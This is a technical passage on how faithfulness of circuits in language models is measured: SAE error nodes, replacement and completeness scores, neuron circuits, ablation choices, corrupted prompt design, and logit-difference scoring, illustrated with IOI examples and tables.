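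The circuit run works the same way at this scale, and it can combine levels of detail, such as individual neurons within MLP layers. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, starts with circuits of heads and MLP layers that reach about 85% faithfulness. It then ranks the neurons in the circuit's MLP layers and uses binary search to find the share the circuit must keep to stay at about 80%. The run ablates the remaining neurons, along with the heads and layers outside the circuit.

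Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things as well, so a second approach learns a new set of units from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

The directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the features, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active each one is (usually zero), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture.

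*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation to turn features into nodes. At each place with an SAE, the run splits the activation into features and error, replaces the features outside the circuit with their average values, then adds everything back together and passes the sum to the next component. The equation doesn't require keeping the error. A researcher can treat it as another node, which the circuit may keep, or always ablate it, and this choice has a large effect on the score.

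### Keeping or removing the reconstruction error

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The SAEs' reconstruction errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Every layer adds its own errors, and *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains that when a model runs with many SAEs and no error terms, these errors accumulate until they nearly destroy its performance. With the error terms included, each SAE reproduces its input exactly, so keeping every node gives back the full model.

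On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But some of those nodes were error nodes, each a vector of 512 numbers, so counting one as equal to a single neuron is hardly fair. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot the scores with error nodes removed. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance and lowered the maximum that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

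The results probably differ because leaving out an attention or MLP error removes part of what one component adds, while leaving out a residual stream error removes part of everything computed so far. *RelP* (2025), which introduces a gradient-based method for ranking nodes, found the same pattern with the same SAEs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum post, also found it in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

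The post's authors also measured faithfulness on individual prompts. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but this fell to 0.526 when they excluded prompts on which the full model had little preference between the two verb forms. On the remaining prompts, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the other half. They selected nodes with an approximation that took less compute than the one Marks and colleagues had used, so the drop is weak evidence about the original circuits.

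*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that keeping the error nodes can favour a worse dictionary. A worse dictionary leaves more of the activation to the error nodes, so the circuit can score well because of information that no feature represents. If the error nodes are removed, a better dictionary gives a more faithful circuit of the same size. A dictionary that captured nothing would leave the entire activation to the error nodes. Pythia-70M has six layers with three SAEs each, so 18 error nodes at each token position would then reproduce the full model perfectly without any interpretable features.

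Two scores are therefore useful, one with the error nodes available and one with all of them ablated. The gap between them shows how much of the behaviour depends on parts that nobody can interpret. It also matters which circuit a score belongs to. To keep one diagram small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node. The resulting circuit, for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They measured even that score only from layer 2 onwards. Components in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words, so there is little reason to expect them to carry over to test sentences with other words.

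### Anthropic's replacement and completeness scores

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained to predict their outputs. Each of the CLT's learned features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper calls the result a replacement model.

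The simplest way to test a replacement model is to run it without any error terms. When this was done with the largest CLT (10 million features) for an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest predictions don't inflate the figure. The test is demanding because a single error anywhere can spoil the output and because later features receive inputs unlike those in training.

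To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add the missing errors back as constants and fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The output then matches the original exactly, whatever the quality of the features. It would have matched even on one disguised request to write malware, where almost all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes and the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

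Comparing outputs is no use here, so they measure how much of the influence on the answer comes through features. They draw an attribution graph, whose edges show how strongly each feature, token or error node contributes to later features and to the logits. Then they compute two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines concisely:

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence that travels from the tokens to the logits entirely through features.
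- The **completeness score** is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more to the logits.

This completeness score is largely unrelated to the completeness that Wang and colleagues require of a circuit. It counts a node that gets 80% of its input from features as 80% explained, even if those features themselves depend on errors. The replacement score counts only paths from input to output that contain no errors.

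On one example prompt, the CLT's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built from ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders, and a longer path is more likely to include an error node. If the completeness score is the probability that each step avoids error nodes, the probability that a whole path avoids them is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for ordinary transcoders. This rough calculation mixes two prompts, but its results are close to both reported replacement scores.

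The full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Their default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70, and 27 nodes gave 0.58. The diagrams in the paper are even smaller, and they chose not to score them because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, scores a hand-picked diagram by counting only the features a researcher has placed in it.

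Both scores are computed without ablating any part of the model, so neither is a faithfulness score in the usual sense. Both also take the attention patterns from the original model, much as the test of the IOI circuit took the MLP layers. This can hide the main part of a mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier word.

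Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism separately by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. This comparison can fail, whereas the outputs are guaranteed to match, so it is better evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

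Other groups have reported higher graph scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But scores from different prompts are hard to compare. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations got longer, and the paper does not settle why.

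### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error to keep or remove. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual objection to such circuits, that they are far too large, rests on comparisons that used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the neurons inside the layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that single neurons tend to develop distinct roles because the nonlinear function acts on each inner neuron separately.

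Ranking neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, and ablating them almost removed the behaviour. The neurons matched the SAE circuits without using error nodes, which the SAE circuits were allowed to include. However, the graph in this test contains only MLP neurons. The attention layers keep running as normal, so the 200 neurons reproduce the behaviour together with all of the model's attention heads.

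*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still finds that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B are about ten times smaller than neuron circuits (226 features against 2,242 neurons at one setting), although both matter about equally to the behaviour. These circuits were found with EAP-IG, so the search method may explain part of the disagreement with Arora and colleagues. The comparison also uses the damage done by removing a circuit, which is a different test from running it alone.

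Some researchers design models to have simpler neurons. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 15 circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 neurons. Each circuit explains a single prompt, and the search kept adding neurons until the circuit met its targets for faithfulness and completeness. The high scores are therefore partly a result of this stopping rule, and the number of neurons needed is more informative.

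Arora and colleagues also scored edges between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they kept about 10% of the candidate edges and reached more than 80% faithfulness. But their run, as they define it, replaces a neuron's activation only when the neuron has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. A pruned edge between two surviving neurons therefore still carries its signal, as $A \to \text{output}$ did when node ablation gave the toy circuit 100%. By Miller and colleagues' rule, the 80% applies to the surviving neurons with all their connections. Testing the claim about which edges matter would still require a run that cuts the other edges.

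## Choosing what replaces the removed connections

A circuit run has to put some value on every edge it removes. Researchers use five kinds of replacement: zeros, noise, averages, activations from another prompt, and learned constants. The choice determines what information the removed edges lose and what they still supply.

Take a head that outputs 11 when a name in the prompt repeats and 9 when none does. The next node subtracts 10, so it passes on +1 or −1. In an IOI prompt a name always repeats. Here is what happens when a researcher ablates this head on such a prompt:

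| Replacement | Head's output | Next node passes on |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 11 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Average over IOI prompts | 11 | +1 |
| Average over prompts with three different names | 9 | −1 |
| Activation on one prompt with three different names | 9 | −1 |

Replacing the removed connections with zero makes the next node pass on a value ten times larger than it ever does normally. Replacing them with their average over IOI prompts removes nothing, because the signal that a name repeats is the same in all of those prompts. Only the last two replacements change "a name repeats" to "no name repeats" without changing anything else.

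### Zeros

Zero ablation takes the least compute, since it needs no second prompt or extra run. It removes everything the activation carried, including whatever is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a built-in offset, as the toy node relies on 10. Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

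Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much of the damage from zero ablation comes from the choice of zero. They set the output of each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small to zero, one at a time, on IOI and recorded the loss, meaning how far the model's output moved from the full model's. Then they looked for the constant that gave the lowest loss in the same place. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the loss that zero did, so the other 89% came from the choice of zero rather than from the missing information.

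### Noise

The researcher can instead corrupt the input with Gaussian noise, by adding random numbers to the token vectors of the key words, then run the model and store the activations. This takes one extra run per prompt and no partner prompt, but the researcher has to choose how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the results are very sensitive to this choice. With slightly less noise than researchers originally used, the model can still recover the right answer.

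Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones ("The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in"). They ran the model on the corrupted input, restored the clean activations of one component or a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far this recovered the correct answer. On factual questions, the peak effect of restoring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. On IOI, the two methods identified different heads as important. With noise, one of the duplicate token heads appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

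Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement, which changed the second "John" to "Mary", preserved this pattern with the two names switched. Under noise, the heads attended almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement whenever a suitable substitute exists. They don't dismiss every result obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peaks.

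### Averages

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the averaging set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters as much as the choice to average. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names because an average over IOI prompts, as in the toy example, would have kept the information that a name repeats. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another.

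The number of prompts averaged also matters. Wang and colleagues used around seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily as the set grows. A likely reason is that an average over few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, all of which are wrong answers. With seven prompts, each contributes a seventh of the average.

An average is usually closer to the model's normal activations than zero is, but the model may never produce it. If a head writes one vector for "the first name repeats" and another for "the second name repeats", the average lies halfway between them and represents neither. Conmy and colleagues prefer activations from real prompts for this reason. Averages take little compute, though, because the researcher runs the model over the set once and reuses the stored result for every clean prompt with the same template.

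### Activations from another prompt

Resample ablation replaces each removed connection's value with one the model produces on a corrupted prompt. This overwrites only the information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. It requires one extra model run per clean prompt, but the greater burden is designing a corrupted partner with the same number of tokens for each clean prompt. For some tasks, no good partner exists.

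The replacement also brings in information about a different prompt. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes information the model needs, from what they call spoofing, where the replacement adds misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. It can also mix clean and corrupted signals in a combination that never occurred in training, even though each signal is normal by itself.

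Miller and colleagues found a clear case in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with averages, it got about a third of the answers right, as random guessing would. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt, it got none right, because the athlete in the corrupted prompt always played a different sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. A circuit in this test has to overcome a wrong answer as well as supply the right one. (The researchers who proposed the circuit only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute them.)

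Miller and colleagues saw a milder version of this on IOI. The IOI circuit scored lower when the removed activations were replaced by those from single three-name prompts than by averages over 100 such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation. The lower score fits the effect of set size, since a single prompt amounts to an averaging set of one.

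### Learned constants

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when $A$ is fixed at $a$. $L$ measures the difference between the two, and $D$ is the distribution of task prompts.

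No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses for each value it might take, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. This applies to zeros, a single overall mean, and activations from a randomly chosen prompt. It doesn't apply to a paired corrupted prompt or to averages that differ by template, because these can still carry information about the prompt.

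Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits under each kind of replacement and compared the circuits' KL divergence from the full model. At 1,000 edges, the divergence with learned constants was 62% lower than with averages and 32% lower than with paired three-name prompts. They attribute the difference to spoofing.

They also argue that optimal ablation assesses hand-found circuits more fairly. With its learned constants, the best circuit they found of the same size as Wang and colleagues' had a loss 29% lower than theirs. With the other replacements, even smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% lower than Wang and colleagues' circuit, which would make the hand-found circuit look poor. But they are assuming that the hand-found circuit is roughly right, which a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

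A learned constant contains no information about any individual prompt, but it can contain information that all the prompts share. For the toy head, the constant with the lowest loss on IOI prompts is 11, which the head already outputs on those prompts. A circuit tested this way only has to detect which name repeats, because the constant supplies the information that one does. Wang and colleagues chose three-name prompts for their averages to remove this information.

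Optimal ablation is also the most expensive option. The constants come from gradient descent, and the best ones depend on the circuit. ACDC and EAP can't search with them, because every candidate circuit would need its own training run. Methods that learn a mask can train the constants at the same time. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, needed about 10,000 gradient updates for each IOI circuit they tested. They scored four circuits on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model:

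| IOI circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |

All four circuits score lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and the hand-found circuit loses about a third of its score. Edge Pruning's circuits match the full model almost exactly under resample ablation, which the method also uses to search for circuits. Under mean ablation, the same circuits overshoot the model by almost half. The choice of ablation also changes which of the four circuits scores closest to 1.

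### The replacement defines the task

These differences arise partly because each ablation requires the circuit to do a different task. Under zero ablation, for example, the IOI circuit has to compute that the next word should be a name, but under mean ablation it doesn't. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on models whose correct circuit is known.

The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so we know which parts perform the computation. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The only head in its second attention layer receives an edge directly from the input and uses only the position of each token from that edge.

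The positional information that an edge carries to an attention head is the same in every prompt. If a researcher replaces the edge's activation with the one from another prompt, the model works as before, so the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. If the researcher replaces it with zeros, the head loses the positional information and the output is wrong, so the edge does belong. The same program and prompts therefore have two correct circuits, depending on the replacement.

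Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this model: ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring (which estimates effects from gradients). They took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but the methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the two node-based methods to work on edges and compared all three with the resample-ablation circuit instead. Every method then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second Tracr model that reverses a sequence, so part of the apparent failure had come from using a reference circuit defined by a different type of ablation.

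The same reasoning applies to larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Their corrupted prompts keep the question and the options but label the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. Because the science is the same in both prompts, the ablated parts can still supply information about which option is right. A circuit could therefore score 1 by turning "the fourth option" into "D", without containing any of the parts that encode the scientific knowledge.

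A circuit that works under one ablation may therefore fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds its circuits with resample ablation and also tests some of them with averages in place of the removed connections. With averages, circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.92. Circuits seem to be more sensitive to the choice of ablation when more edges are ablated, so the smallest circuits, which are the most attractive to interpret, depend on it most. Circuits that still work under a different ablation generally keep most of the model.

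### When the search and the test use different replacements

The MIB benchmark shows how much this choice matters when comparing search methods. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds of replacement and tested all the resulting circuits with resample ablation. The scores below are CMD, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For IOI on GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75.

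| Task and model | Found with corrupted prompts | Found with averages | Found with learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Circuits found with corrupted prompts also beat those found with averages on all eight other combinations of task and model. This is expected, because EAP with an average in its formula ranks edges by the estimated damage from inserting averages, but the test inserts something else.

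Corrupted prompts lose their advantage when the standard is a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues also used a model trained to contain a particular IOI circuit and measured how often EAP ranks an edge from that circuit above one from outside it. EAP did this 78% of the time with averages, 77% with learned constants and 73% with corrupted prompts. These gaps are small and come from one model, but they suggest that corrupted prompts do best in the main comparison largely because the test uses them too.

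The figures for learned constants are weak evidence about optimal ablation as Li and Janson intended it. To save computing time, Mueller and colleagues trained the constants in advance, for one component at a time with the rest of the model intact, rather than fitting them to each circuit.

A researcher who wants a circuit for a well-defined contrast should therefore use the same replacement to find the circuit and to test it, then repeat the test with a different replacement to see how much the result depends on that choice. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran its main experiments with zeros, then repeated them with averages over corrupted prompts.

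### Designing the corrupted prompt

Resample ablation tests only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country. Before writing a corrupted prompt, it helps to list what the circuit is supposed to compute, and then to check that each item changes between the two prompts.

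For the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", there are at least four reasonable corruptions:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Its answer | What changes | What the ablated parts still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Sally | none | whether a name repeats | both candidate names and their positions |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | which name repeats, and where it first appeared | both candidate names, and that one repeats |
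| John and Mary … Mary | John | which name repeats | the position of the repeated name, and that one repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | none | all the names, and whether one repeats | the grammar, and that a name is due |

The second and third corruptions both change the answer from "Mary" to "John", but the third keeps the first occurrence of the repeated name in second place, as in the clean prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate token heads signal a repetition by writing the position of the earlier occurrence. A head that passes on only this position gives the same output on the clean prompt and the third corruption, so ablating it does not change the circuit's output. The second corruption moves the earlier occurrence to first place, so a circuit without the head would receive a signal pointing to the wrong name.

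Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corruption can change which heads a search detects. When they replaced only the second "John" with "Mary", they detected one of the three name mover heads. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones, almost every variant of their method detected all three. They recommend trying several corruptions when a prompt has more than one key word.

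Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring a model, because these narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the proposed mechanism is supposed to handle. For IOI, that means using the fourth corruption or something close to it. A faithfulness score based on the first corruption is still valid, but it applies to the easier task of noticing a repetition when the two candidate names are already available.

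A published score should come with an example of the corrupted prompt, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use "ABC" for prompts that replace all three names, as in the fourth corruption, while in MIB it means the first corruption, which changes only the last name.

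## Comparing the logit differences of circuit and full model

The full model and the circuit each produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Most researchers reduce each set of logits to one number, the logit difference (the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" on the IOI prompt). Researchers can turn the two logit differences into a score and average over prompts in different ways, and these choices can determine whether the same circuit looks perfect or badly wrong.

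### Why researchers use the logit difference

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring the logit difference to the logit or probability of the right answer alone. One is that the difference is unaffected by components that promote both answers equally. Suppose a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each because it promotes names in general. This leaves the logit difference unchanged, but measuring only the logit of "Mary" would make the head seem important even though it favours neither name.

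The other reason is that the logit difference is linear in the residual stream. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed vector $w$ for that token. Since the residual stream is the sum of the node outputs $z_u$, the logit difference is also a sum, with one term per node:

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_u (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})^\top z_u$$

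A term of 0.5 in this sum adds 0.5 to the logit difference whatever the total, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the total. If the two names were the only options, raising the logit difference from 0 to 0.5 would raise that probability from 50% to 62%, but raising it from 4 to 4.5 would only raise the probability from 98.2% to 98.9%. The sum is approximate, because GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream just before computing the logits, and the scale depends on all the nodes together.

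Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference in MIB because Zhang and Nanda recommend it, but add that no measure is perfect. The measure, like the corrupted prompt, helps define the task.

Some tasks have many right answers. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) study whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. They take the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtract the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They also tried probabilities, but the resulting scores fell within a narrow range.

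Averages are safer than sums here because the two lists can differ in length. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lists contain 401 nouns for people and 434 for things. Adding 0.1 to every logit in the vocabulary doesn't change any probability or the difference of averages, but it shifts the difference of sums by 3.3.

### Three scores from the same two numbers

Wang and colleagues write $F(C)$ for the circuit's average logit difference over IOI prompts and $F(M)$ for the full model's. They measure faithfulness by the gap between the two, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which is 0.46 for the IOI circuit. The circuit's average is 87% of the full model's 3.56, which implies that it is about 3.10. The gap alone doesn't show which average is higher, because a circuit with an average of 4.02 would have the same gap.

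The gap between the circuit's and the full model's logit differences is easy to misread as a score because lower is better. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup name movers or the heads that lower the right name's logit, and report "a faithfulness score of 0.1" for it. This means that its average logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, not that it recovers 10% of the behaviour. By this measure, it is more faithful than the 26-head circuit. They prefer the larger circuit because the simpler one is easier to prove incomplete.

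Gaps in logits are also hard to compare across tasks. A gap of 0.46 is fairly small when the full model's average logit difference is 3.56. For the small model that completes Python documentation, the average is 0.48, so the same gap could mean that the circuit had lost almost all of the logit difference.

Dividing one average by the other avoids this problem. Miller and colleagues express the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ as a percentage and call it the logit difference recovered. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio, with probabilities in place of logits, under the name "soft faithfulness".

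The plain ratio puts the bottom of the scale at a logit difference of 0, where the model has no preference between the two tokens. But a fully ablated model may not end up there. If the corrupted prompt has an answer of its own, replacing every activation makes the model prefer that answer, and its logit difference is negative. Hanna and colleagues therefore measure the circuit's progress from the corrupted result to the clean one:

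$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's result, $b$ is the full model's result on the clean prompts, and $b'$ is its result on the corrupted prompts. They normalise because each of their six tasks has a measure with a different range. Mueller and colleagues write the same score with the empty circuit $\varnothing$ as the zero point, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model:

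$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The two formulas give the same score under resample ablation, because an empty circuit then gives exactly the corrupted result. Under zero or mean ablation, their scores can differ, and only the second formula still gives an empty circuit a score of 0.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. The score depends on where the corrupted run ends up:

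| Corrupted run | Gap | Plain ratio | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 75% | 7/8 = 88% |
| −1 | 1 | 75% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| +1 | 1 | 75% | 2/3 = 67% |

The circuit's logit difference is 1 below the full model's in every row. Normalised faithfulness divides that shortfall by the gap between the full model's logit difference and the corrupted one, which is 8 in the first row and 3 in the last.

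On IOI, how much the plain ratio and the normalised score differ depends on the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompts that Hanna and colleagues use leave "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so $b'$ is close to 0 and the two scores nearly agree. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, $b'$ may be close to −4. A circuit with no preference between the names then scores 4/8, or 50%, so that score is no evidence that the circuit does any of the task. Even a circuit that prefers the wrong name by a logit difference of 1 scores 38%. A published score is therefore much easier to interpret if it comes with the three raw logit differences used to compute it.

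### Scores above 1 and below 0

Both the plain ratio and the normalised score can exceed 1, usually because the circuit omits components that reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues identify two such heads for IOI in GPT-2 small and call them negative name movers. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

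Whether a score of 1.2 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used faithfulness for two purposes. Some want the components that help the model do a task, in which case 1.2 is a good result. Others want every component that affects the behaviour, whether it helps or hurts, in which case 1.2 is as inaccurate as 0.8. MIB has a separate score for each purpose.

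A minimum faithfulness score doesn't exclude circuits that score well above 1, the score of a circuit that matches the full model. Punzo and colleagues choose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. In a version of their task that ends with a person's or thing's name, a circuit in Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.54. It would pass the threshold, although its error of 0.54 is more than three times the 0.15 that the threshold allows below 1.

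Scores below 0 have different meanings under the two formulas. If the full model prefers the right answer, a negative plain ratio means that the circuit prefers the wrong one. A negative normalised score means that the circuit does worse than the corrupted run. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 again:

| Corrupted run | Circuit | Plain ratio | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
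| −1 | −0.5 | −13% | +10% |
| +1 | +0.5 | +13% | −17% |

The first circuit gives the wrong answer but still does slightly better than an empty circuit. The second does worse than an empty circuit, even though it gives the right answer. A circuit can do worse than an empty one if it keeps edges that lower the right answer's logit but omits edges that raise it.

Negative scores occur in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores GPT-2 circuits for IOI that EAP selected separately for each order of the names. Each circuit has 5% of the model's edges. Researchers call prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" ABBA, after the order in which the names appear once "Mary" completes the sentence. If "John" comes first in the opening clause, the prompt is BABA. The ABBA circuit scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and the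 BABA circuit scored 0.12 on BABA prompts, so both failed even on the type of prompt EAP had used to select them.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports negative scores as they are instead of raising them to 0, because the sign is informative. Raising them to 0 would also inflate averages. For example, scores of −50% and 90% on two prompts average 20%, but they would average 45% if the negative score were raised to 0.

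### The order of averaging

A faithfulness score normally covers many prompts, and there are two natural ways to combine them. Let $M_i$ and $C_i$ be the full model's and the circuit's logit differences on prompt $i$. One can average the logit differences first and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average the ratios:

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i M_i} \qquad\qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{C_i}{M_i}$$

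Two prompts are enough to show how far apart these can be:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit minus full model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 500% |
| Mean | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0 | 295% |

The ratio of means is 2.05/2.05, or 100%, and the mean of ratios is 295%. Neither shows that the circuit was off by 0.4 on both prompts. The two errors cancel out in the ratio of means. Wang and colleagues average over prompts before they subtract, so the errors would cancel out in their gap too, making it 0. The mean of ratios is so high because the second error is four times as large as the logit difference it is divided by.

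Rewriting the ratio of means shows how the two are related:

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i M_i} = \sum_i \frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}\cdot\frac{C_i}{M_i}$$

The ratio of means is an average of the ratios on individual prompts, weighted by each prompt's share of the full model's total logit difference. It gives the first prompt 98% of the weight and the second 2%, while the mean of ratios weights them equally. The mean of ratios is therefore higher whenever the circuit tends to recover a larger share on prompts where the full model's preference is weaker.

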